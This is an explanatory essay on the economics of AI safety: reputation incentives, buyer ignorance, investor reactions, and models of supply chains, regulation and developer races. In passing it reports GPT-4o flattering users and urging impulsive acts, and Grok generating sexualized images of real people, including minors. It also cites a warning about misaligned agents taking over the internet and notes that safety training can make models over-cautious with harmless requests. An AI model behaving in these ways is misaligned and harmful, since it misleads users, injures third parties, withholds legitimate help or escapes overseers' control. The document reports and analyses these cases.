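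A provider that tests its model thoroughly can struggle to prove its quality to buyers, as the seller of a good used car does. If a pharmacy buying a model can't distinguish it from one that a rival barely tested, it won't pay extra, and the careful provider has to absorb the cost of the tests. The provider can try to show that its model is safe with a warranty, certification or outside evaluation. Volvo's buyers could look up crash-test results, but AI developers and evaluators have no settled method for measuring some of the most important risks.

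Ignorance can also lead to too much safety. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi points out that people tend to overestimate small risks of death, such as botulism, and so might pay for more protection than they need. He thinks underestimation is a bigger problem with hidden risks, such as a dangerous combination of drugs that nobody has told the patient about. The pharmacy's customer consults the assistant because she can't judge such risks herself.

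### When a reputation is worth protecting

A firm may make a safe product even if buyers can't tell in advance whether it is safe, because they might find out later. Suppose the firm earns a margin *m* in each period, and cutting corners on safety would save it *c*. With probability *q*, buyers discover the cut corners and never buy from the firm again. The firm values a dollar next period at *d* dollars today, where the discount factor *d* is less than 1.

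Discovery would cost the firm its margin in every later period. Today those margins are worth *dm* + *d*²*m* + *d*³*m* and so on, which adds up to *dm*/(1 − *d*). The firm loses this amount with probability *q*, so it will stay safe only if

*c* ≤ *q* · *d* · *m* / (1 − *d*)

If a firm earns a margin of 10 each period and has a discount factor of 0.9, its future business is worth 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 90. If buyers have a 50% chance of discovering that it cut corners, the firm will give up any saving of 45 or less to protect its reputation. If the chance is 1%, the limit drops to 0.9, and the firm will cut corners to save even a tenth of one period's margin. A firm that considers cutting corners in every period faces the same limit.

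Steps 2 and 3 of market discipline determine much of *q*. Suppose the pharmacy's provider skips its tests and the model harms a customer as a result. As a made-up example, say the customer has a 30% chance of realizing that the advice was wrong and, if she does, a 50% chance of telling the pharmacy. If she tells the pharmacy, it has a 40% chance of tracing the error to the model. Multiplying these chances gives a *q* of only 6%, which makes the limit 5.4.

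The formula also assumes that customers leave for good, but most Tylenol customers came back after the deaths. By the end of 1982, the brand's market share was only about a third below its old level. If the firm in the example lost only a third of its future business on discovery, the limits would fall from 45 to 15 and from 0.9 to 0.3. Future business is also worth less to an impatient firm. With a discount factor of 0.5, which might suit a startup that could run out of money next year, it is worth 10 instead of 90.

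For catastrophic harm, what matters is how much the firm would lose if discovered. If that loss is 90, the firm would not spend 100 on a precaution to protect its reputation, even if discovery were certain and however many lives the precaution might save.

### Business customers

A business that buys a language model can discover problems more easily than a consumer can. If a pharmacy's AI assistant answers 100,000 questions a month and 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, staff who checked all the records could find about ten dangerous answers a month. A customer who asks 20 questions a year has a 1-in-500 chance of getting one that year. The pharmacy also has lawyers, a brand to protect, and enough spending power to make a provider take its complaints seriously.

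Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, thinks that customers reward safety. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compares publishing a model's limits and jailbreaks to a car maker publishing crash-test results. The comparison holds only in part, because car buyers could also see how rival makers did in the same tests.

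Anthropic has done well with businesses. WIRED reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and large companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

These gains fit Amodei's account, but they would also fit a simpler one in which Claude was better at writing code. Sales figures can't show which is right. That would require evidence of how customers choose between models with similar ability and prices but different safety records, or of whether they pay more for the safer one.

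Business customers care most about the risks a model poses to their own business. A pharmacy wants a model that won't invent a dosage or cause bad publicity. It has much less reason to care whether the same model helps someone else break into a hospital's computers. Customers still wanted the model that Anthropic held back because of the risk of cyberattacks.

### Consumers and flattery

Another problem is that consumers enjoy some hazards. Sycophancy is the best-documented example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

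OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a sycophantic update. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

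Supporters of the market argument can point out that OpenAI fixed the model's flattery within days, without a regulator's order. Many users had complained that it made the model unusable, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). But users' preferences had also helped cause the flattery, both in training and in the decision to release the model. People noticed it because it was blatant. A slightly milder version would have done just as well in the A/B test and might never have caused a backlash.

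Experiments suggest that consumers prefer a moderate amount of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed the actions users described about 50% more often than people do. They then ran two experiments with about 800 participants each. In one, participants read an AI's reply to an invented dispute. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a flattering AI or one willing to disagree.

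After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right than other participants did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on customer satisfaction would conclude that the flattering version was better.

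People in that study used only one kind of AI, so they had nothing to compare it with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then said which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice, so many of them seem to have put company ahead of good advice. Still, nearly half chose one of the other two, which leaves a sizable market for a more honest product.

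OpenAI met the same preference again in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies their campaign. Sam Altman brought the model back for paying users, and in October he promised a new version with more of the personality users had liked. They wanted GPT-4o without the April update that OpenAI had rolled back, and wanting a warm chatbot is not the same as wanting a harmful one. But OpenAI was under commercial pressure to make its product more like a friend six months after learning how that could go wrong.

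### Grok and the Pentagon dispute

In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it would undress people in photographs. Grok was soon producing thousands of sexualized images an hour, according to Social Media Today, and many appeared on X, Musk's social network. The images showed real women and, in some cases, minors. Several governments opened investigations.

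Grok's use went up. Sherwood News reported that the app climbed from 44th to 4th place in Apple's app store. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites data from the research firm Apptopia showing that Grok's US share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. The shares Reuters gives for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out smaller rivals. Kantrowitz (2026), using Apptopia's data on daily users of chatbot apps, puts Grok's January share at 15.2%.

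An analyst told Reuters that Grok had probably grown mainly because of promotion on X, which had put the chatbot in its navigation bar and bundled it with paid subscriptions. The scandal may therefore have attracted few users, but it didn't drive away enough users to stop the growth. In February, an xAI executive boasted to staff that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days.

Grok's downloads fell later, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, and its share of the US market was down to 8.7% by June, according to Apptopia (2026). Users may have been punishing Grok belatedly. Social Media Today suggests instead that Grok lost its appeal when X restricted some of its functions to paying users. That can't be the whole explanation, because Reuters found in February that the chatbot would still make such images when asked. Publicity had also faded by then, and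 Claude and Gemini were growing.

Most of the people whom Grok harmed were the subjects of the photographs, not its customers, so market discipline had little to work with.

Consumers turned to a company that had taken a stand on safety in February 2026. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to loosen its safeguards on military uses of Claude, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead. On February 28, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, according to the app analysts Sensor Tower (2026). Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, as Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

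The effect lasted beyond the first weekend. In Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Claude's share of the US market for chatbot apps rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. Survey figures for Claude's reach are more modest. In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in March to 4.3% in April. The first poll came after the rush had begun, so it may have missed some of the increase. Many of the new users also kept their old chatbot. Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

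This is the best evidence here that consumers can reward a safety commitment, but the case was unusual. No product had failed, and nobody had to trace a hidden harm to its cause. Anthropic's refusal was front-page news, President Trump had attacked the company by name, and many people who switched were probably expressing a view about the military or the president. A provider that quietly improved its tests for bad medical advice could not expect a similar response.

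### Investors

If an incident is going to drive away a company's customers or lead to lawsuits, the company's share price should fall as soon as investors hear about it. Economists measure this with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then compare that with how it moved when the news came out. If a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, it should rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If it falls 2% instead, its "abnormal return" is −3.2%.

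Comparing a company's share price with an industry index can overstate its loss from bad news. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economics consultancy Brattle, explains that bad news about one chipmaker, such as Intel, can raise the share price of a rival, such as AMD. An index that includes the rival then rises too, which makes Intel's loss look bigger than it was.

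In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell after the failures, with larger declines in recent years and at small firms. Failures of accuracy lowered share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Critics of the market argument would predict roughly this order, because an inaccurate service affects the customer who pays for it, while an unfair one often hurts somebody else, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

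*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger effect, an average abnormal return of −21% after AI incidents, but it covered only five American financial firms, so one or two collapses could account for most of the average. Research on cyberattacks gives another reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Marechal, Celeny and colleagues) examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and corrected for two common sources of bias, the rise in share volatility around such events and the tendency of different firms' returns to move together. After these corrections, it found no statistically significant effect across the market.

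None of this directly covers the flattering GPT-4o or Grok's images, because OpenAI and xAI were private companies at the time. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, weeks after the Grok scandal, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. But Musk controlled both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what outside investors thought.

Investors might also respond to AI risks in general rather than to single incidents. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares more exposed to news about a type of AI risk earn different returns. Only exposure to news about misinformation had a consistent effect. Heavy coverage of misinformation tended to coincide with more policy attention and clearer rules, so investors may have been reacting more to regulation than to the harm itself.

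Company filings offer another way to see which harms also hurt the company that made the product. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

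Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Tesla had warned investors in advance about the type of risk in 93% of its incidents, most of which involved driver assistance, and Meta in 41%. Companies that only deployed an AI system had given such warnings in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only provided one. This may mean that deployers pay less attention to AI's risks, though some may rely on general warnings about faulty products.

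The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies still disclosed almost no harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm mainly when someone can make them pay for it. They can't prove this because they observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. Their sample also leaves out private developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

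Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so buyers and investors mostly have to learn about them from journalists. Public disclosure can lead companies to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that injuries in American mines fell after a law made operators include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI providers reduced their systems' error gaps after an independent audit published them. The EU AI Act won't give buyers this information, since it requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

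## How much safety a profit-seeking supply chain pays for

A company that loses money after accidents has a reason to prevent them, but it will stop paying for precautions once another precaution would cost more than it saves. With an AI product, the provider can train a safer model, and the company that deploys it, such as a pharmacy, can add its own training and checks. Each company would prefer that the other pay for this work.

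Several recent papers model this situation mathematically. They show which assumptions the market argument depends on and how a rule for one company can change what the other does. They contain no data on real accidents, so they can't be used to measure how safe AI products are.

### One provider and several deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a provider that sells access to several competing deployers, such as rival pharmacy chains. The language model makes each chain's work cheaper, but it sometimes causes accidents, such as bad advice, which cost the chain money through penalties or a damaged reputation. Training on more safety examples makes accidents rarer. The companies act in this order:

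1. The provider decides how many safety examples to train on.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Each company acts knowing what happened earlier and tries to maximize its own profit. In the basic version, accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

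The provider's examples improve every deployer's product, while a deployer's examples improve only its own. Each deployer example counts for more, though, because it fits that deployer's business better. Tsoy adds the two contributions to get a product's safety level, measured in deployer examples.

### How much a deployer spends

A deployer keeps adding examples until one more would cost as much as it saves. It therefore aims for this safety level:

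*k*ₘ = (*β* · *b* · *A* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

- *β* (beta) is how quickly accidents fall as the safety level rises. If *β* is 1, doubling the level halves the accidents that training can prevent.
- *b* is the cost of those avoidable accidents, per unit sold, for a model with only basic safety.
- *A* is how much profit a deployer loses when its cost per unit rises by one. It is larger for a deployer that sells more.
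- *λ* (lambda) is what the deployer pays for each safety example.

If the provider's contribution already exceeds *k*ₘ, the deployer adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that *β* is 1, *bA*/*λ* is 10,000, and the provider's own investment is too small to set the total. The deployer then aims for a safety level of 100, the square root of 10,000. If an example costs $1 and the provider contributes almost nothing, the deployer spends about $100 on examples and loses another $100 to avoidable accidents.

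If the deployer bears only a quarter of the accident cost and customers or strangers bear the rest, the 10,000 becomes 2,500, the safety level falls to 50, and avoidable accidents double. These accidents now do $200 of damage, of which the deployer pays $50. Including the $50 it spends on examples, the deployer pays $100 in total, compared with $125 if it had stayed at a level of 100. Everyone else loses $150, up from $75 at that level.

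If the deployer bore only 1% of the cost, the level would fall to 10, with ten times as many avoidable accidents as at 100. Accidents rise less when extra examples help less. With a *β* of one-third, a deployer that bears a quarter of the cost cuts its safety level by about 65%, but accidents rise by only 41%.

A company that bears only part of the harm therefore buys only part of the safety.

### Competition between deployers

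Tsoy finds that deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. When a deployer, such as a pharmacy chain, has fewer accidents, its costs fall and it takes customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains much less than the chain does, because the rivals lose those customers. If the chains could agree on how much to spend on safety, they would all spend less. Competition here raises safety spending, the opposite of what Amanda Askell feared.

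The level that is best for industry profit is a low standard, though. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an invented market. The deployers' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, *β* is 1, the provider contributes little, and the numbers are scaled so that two deployers choose a level of 100. "Market welfare" is industry profit plus what customers gain from buying the product, excluding any direct harm to them from accidents. The last column includes that harm, assuming that customers lose $3 for every $1 that avoidable accidents cost the deployer and that training can prevent all such harm.

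| Number of deployers | Level they choose | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare | Best when harm to customers counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 | 203 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 | 158 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 | 122 |

With ten deployers, competition pushes safety slightly above the level that is best for market welfare. But in every row, deployers choose only about half the level that would be best if customers' injuries counted. Tsoy's main analysis uses market welfare, which excludes those injuries, so its finding that firms can invest "too much" is weak evidence of whether products are safe enough for their users.

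Counting harm to customers does not always raise the best level of safety training. Training lowers a deployer's costs, so the deployer sells more. If training can't prevent most of the harm, the extra sales may hurt more people than the training protects.

Safety in the table also falls as the number of deployers grows, because each sells less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents. Making the products more alike reduces profits, which discourages investment, but it also makes customers more willing to switch to a rival with lower costs. As the products become more alike, the deployers' target falls at first and then rises, but the fall is much larger. With five deployers and a *β* of 1, Tsoy's formula gives a drop of about 26% and then a recovery of about 1%.

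### How much of the benefit reaches the provider

The provider may invest too little, because deployers keep part of the benefit. Suppose it has 20 deployers, each aiming for a safety level of 100, and an example costs $1 whoever buys it. The provider's examples are less relevant than a deployer's own, so suppose they raise every product's safety level by the square root of their number, so that 25 examples add 5 and 100 add 10.

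Going from 25 examples to 100 would cost the provider $75. Each deployer could then buy five fewer examples, saving the 20 deployers $100 in total, so the companies together would be $25 better off. But if the provider can capture only half of the savings in its fee negotiations, it would get back only $50 of the $75, so it stays at 25 examples. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for the extra examples, but each negotiates its own fee and has no reason to pay for savings that go to its rivals.

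In this example the shortfall wastes money but causes no accidents, because the deployers make up the difference and the level stays at 100. The shortfall makes products less safe only when the provider contributes more than the deployers' target, because the deployers then add nothing. A provider with many deployers can exceed that target, because all of them pay fees for the same training. If each deployer's target stayed at 100, the provider would exceed it with more than 400 deployers. With 800, it would bring the level to about 126, compared with about 159 if it captured the whole benefit.

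More competition among deployers can therefore lower or raise total safety. While deployers set the level of safety, adding more of them lowers it, because each has fewer sales to protect. Once the provider sets the level, adding deployers raises it, because more fees depend on the same training. Anthropic has far more than 400 business customers, so the second case may be realistic for qualities that nearly all of them want, such as not insulting people. It is less likely to apply to specialized knowledge, such as which pills are safe to take together.

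The provider also invests more in safety when it charges a subscription rather than a fee for each token (a small piece of text that the model processes). Unlike a subscription, a per-token fee discourages deployers from using the model, and the provider earns less from it.

Tsoy also considers a provider that has to pay for accidents. If the law only moves some of the cost from deployers to the provider, safety stays the same, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. If the law adds new costs, the provider and deployers both have more reason to prevent accidents, at least when training can prevent most of them.

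### What a minimum standard does

Suppose a regulator sets a minimum safety level, measured in examples, for every deployed product. If deployers already choose 100 examples, a minimum of 80 changes nothing. A minimum of 150 makes each deployer add 50, and avoidable accidents fall by a third. Each deployer's total cost of examples and accidents rises from $200 to about $217. The provider does not invest less in response, and it may invest more.

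The case for the rule is much stronger when accidents mostly hurt other people. A deployer that bears a quarter of the cost of accidents chooses a safety level of 50. Requiring a level of 100 costs the deployer $25 and saves everyone else $75. If the deployer bore the full cost of accidents, it would choose 100 without the rule.

A very strict standard can stop deployers from using the model. If the model saves a deployer $300 before the cost of accidents and safety training, and the provider contributes almost nothing, the deployer will stop using it once the required minimum passes about 262. That prevents the accidents, but customers lose any benefit the model would have brought them.

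If a standard applied only to the provider, requiring 100 examples instead of 25 would save the industry $25 but leave the safety level at 100, because the 20 deployers would cut back. To make products safer, the regulator would have to push the provider's contribution past the deployers' target, which here takes more than 10,000 examples. A rule that is too strict could make the provider leave the market. Tsoy suggests subsidies as an alternative, which can raise both safety and profits but cost public money.

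### How a weak standard can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum below the market level is harmless, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a minimum can make products less safe than they would be without regulation.

The basic economic model has one provider and one deployer, who agree on how to split the revenue. The provider then builds an AI model with some level of safety, and the deployer adds more. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it contributes. In the simplest case, with an equal split and no regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.50.

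Suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The provider can now contribute nothing and leave the deployer to supply all 0.49. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the deployer's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business. With an equal split, the same thing happens at any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50, so a badly chosen standard could reduce safety by almost a quarter.

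In the Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares letting them do so to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their own checks.

The two models differ mainly in how the deployer reacts when the provider does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a deployer under no rule adds 0.25 to safety whatever the provider does, so a provider that contributed nothing would halve both the product's safety and its own revenue. The rule protects the provider from that loss by making the deployer make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, the deployer makes up the shortfall even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

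The timing of the deal also affects the provider's incentive to invest in safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the split before they invest, so a provider that invests less keeps the same share. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates after investing, and a less safe AI model earns it a lower fee. Tsoy attributes the different results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and limited treatment of competition and bargaining.

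Both kinds of deployer probably exist. A hospital that finds a model worse at medical questions might add checks, as Tsoy assumes, while a small firm might run the same brief tests on any model it buys. However, both economic models assume that the deployer knows how safe the provider's AI model is. A pharmacy that can't judge this won't know how much safety to add to a weaker model, and the provider could then invest less in safety than either economic model predicts.

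Laufer and colleagues find that regulation can help everyone if it sets suitable standards for both companies. If the provider has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked this outcome without a rule, but each would have gained by cutting its own contribution after the other had agreed to do more. The rule makes their promises credible, which may be one reason some AI developers ask for regulation.

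PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* notes that American states have mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and insurance, while federal attention has gone largely to the developers of advanced models. A state rule for deployers could therefore backfire, but only if it demands no more than companies would do anyway. Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

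### How a less careful newcomer can win

Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, whereas *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes that safety and usefulness conflict. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also become too cautious with harmless ones.

In one model of the AI market, an established developer competes with a newcomer. Each divides its training data between performance and safety, and users choose whichever AI model performs better. The public and regulators watch the established company more closely, so it has to meet a stricter safety limit to protect its reputation. Meeting that limit reduces its performance somewhat, so the newcomer can catch up with less data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount.

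The newcomer's advantage grows as the established company gets larger. At first the newcomer needs about as much data as the established company. Later, assuming a rate of improvement measured in real language models, the newcomer has to multiply its data by less than six to keep up when the established company multiplies its own by ten. Eventually the newcomer can keep up without adding any data.

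This makes the market less concentrated, but the newcomer wins by being less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom. Reputational pressure falls mainly on companies that people watch. A law that covers only large developers, as California's does, could also help less careful newcomers.

Holding both companies to similar limits would shrink this advantage but would make it harder to enter the market. When the gap is wide, the newcomer needs nearly eight times as much data each time its performance advantage halves, and the increase is even larger when the gap is narrow.

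Jagadeesan and colleagues leave out deployers and don't ask whether the newcomer survives in the long run. If it grows, it will presumably attract more scrutiny. They also assume that users care only about performance. If business customers will pay for safety, as Daniela Amodei says, safety training is partly a selling point, and the newcomer's advantage is smaller.

### What the models leave out

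Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to make every company comply. New York has not achieved that even for e-bike batteries, which are much easier to test than language models. Regulators can't enforce a minimum safety level of 150 unless they can measure a model's safety.

The deployers in Tsoy's model are all alike, and the language model changes their costs only slightly, so none of them can use it to drive the others out of business. These assumptions may fit pharmacies with a chat assistant better than industries that AI is changing quickly. Tsoy's model also leaves out the pressure to release products early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies that pressure, as does the work on races between developers in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

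Tsoy covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. Developers can estimate how fast common mistakes become rarer because they can count them, but they can't do this for a disaster that has never happened. The formula also puts no limit on a company's losses, so it would overstate the company's incentive to prevent a disaster.

Even the broader welfare measure counts only harm to customers. If a criminal uses the model to attack a stranger's computer, the measure leaves out the harm to the stranger.

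## Harm to strangers and the race between developers

People who buy nothing from an AI company can't take their money elsewhere when its product harms them. Competition may put them at greater risk, because a developer that spends time protecting strangers can fall behind one that doesn't.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

Suppose a criminal pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to write messages that trick retired people out of their savings. He is satisfied with the product, and his victims can't tell from a message whether a model wrote it, let alone which company's.

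A filter that stops scammers uses computing power, which costs the provider money, and it will sometimes annoy honest customers, such as a bank that is refused sample scam messages for training its staff. Suppose the filter costs the provider $5 million a year, including lost sales, and prevents $100 million of theft. The filter is clearly worthwhile for society, but it is profitable for the provider only if the provider would otherwise bear more than 5% of the victims' losses, through lawsuits, bad publicity or pressure from governments.

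Cyberattacks create the same problem, even though many of the victims are businesses that buy AI themselves. When an attacker locks a hospital's files, the hospital usually can't tell which model he used. Even if it could, switching providers would not protect it, because the attacker would keep his own subscription. The attack may bring AI companies some business, since the hospital now wants better defenses and AI models are good at finding security flaws.

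AI providers are best placed to trace crimes committed with their products, because they can read what their users typed. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Companies have a commercial reason not to investigate thoroughly, because publishing such an analysis means admitting that their product helped an attacker, but Anthropic and OpenAI still publish theirs.

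Robin Hanson's case for light regulation depends partly on how much of AI's harm reaches outsiders, and nobody has good figures on that. Bengio and colleagues write that people have clearly used AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, but that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remain limited.

### The limit set by a firm's assets

A large company could compensate the victims of most frauds but not those of a catastrophe, and its owners can lose no more than their shares are worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money that the firm doesn't have.

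Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000. To society, it is worth a thousandth of the damage the disaster would cause. To the firm's owners, it is worth a thousandth of that damage or of the firm's value, whichever is smaller, even if the law makes the firm liable for everything. Anthropic, a convenient yardstick for a large AI company, went public on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

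| Damage from the disaster | Value of the precaution to society | Value to a firm worth $1.5 trillion | Value to a startup worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $300 million | $300 million | $1 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 million |
| $15 trillion | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 million |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the scale shown in the top row. If the law held a company as valuable as Anthropic liable, its owners would have reason to take such a loss fully into account. But if the disaster would cause $15 trillion in damage, they would turn down a $2 billion precaution worth $15 billion to society. The startup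 would refuse to spend $2 million in any of the three cases.

The victims of a disaster could collect far less than Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. Most of that valuation reflects investors' hopes for future profits, which would largely vanish when the disaster became known. The roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its offering would cover about a quarter of a $300 billion loss. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the rest.

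A large enough disaster could kill the people who run AI companies and their families. This gives them a reason for caution, beyond the value of their shares, that the table leaves out. Their loss would still be a small part of the total harm, and the danger may deter them less if they think a rival will take the same risk anyway.

### The evidence on speed and safety

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. It recommends no policies, but it lists market failure as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI's risks. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace, and many of AI's harms fall on third parties. Its example is sexual imagery made without consent, which causes victims psychological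 and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product.

Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose out to firms that put speed first. For example, a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Governments may face a similar choice between safety measures and faster progress at home, particularly if they believe other countries are not taking similar measures. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

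The evidence cited for these passages is mostly indirect, and little of it measures what an AI company does when a rival gets ahead. The sources on market failure include a textbook on environmental policy, a review of the economics of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-term thinking in the financial crisis. The sources on speed and safety are mostly mathematical models of races, along with a 2019 paper that Amanda Askell wrote with two colleagues. A review of the safety research that AI companies publish is closer to direct evidence.

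Tobacco and pollution show that firms can keep doing harm for decades when it is profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, because some were founded by people who say they entered the business to make AI safer. The race models address whether good intentions survive competition.

### A model of the race

One of the models that Bengio and colleagues cite is also among the simplest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down. The race works like this:

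1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ* (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins by building its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if its *e* is 0, while an *e* of 1 makes losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster.

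The value of *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is 1, a team can make up for any shortage of skill by dropping all its precautions. If *µ* is 10, dropping them makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible difference in skill.

In the simplest case there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Suppose both start at a safety level of 0.9, so each has a 50% chance of winning. One team considers cutting its level by 0.01.

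- **What it gains:** its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so the gain is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.
- **What it risks:** in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. That costs it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The cut is worthwhile, so the team makes it. The other team reasons the same way, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and neither team can do better by changing only its own level, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

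Both teams would have been better off if neither had cut corners. With full precautions, each would have had a 50% chance of success instead of 25%.

The same reasoning gives the safety level for any number of teams, *n*:

*s* = *µ* / (*e* · *n*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

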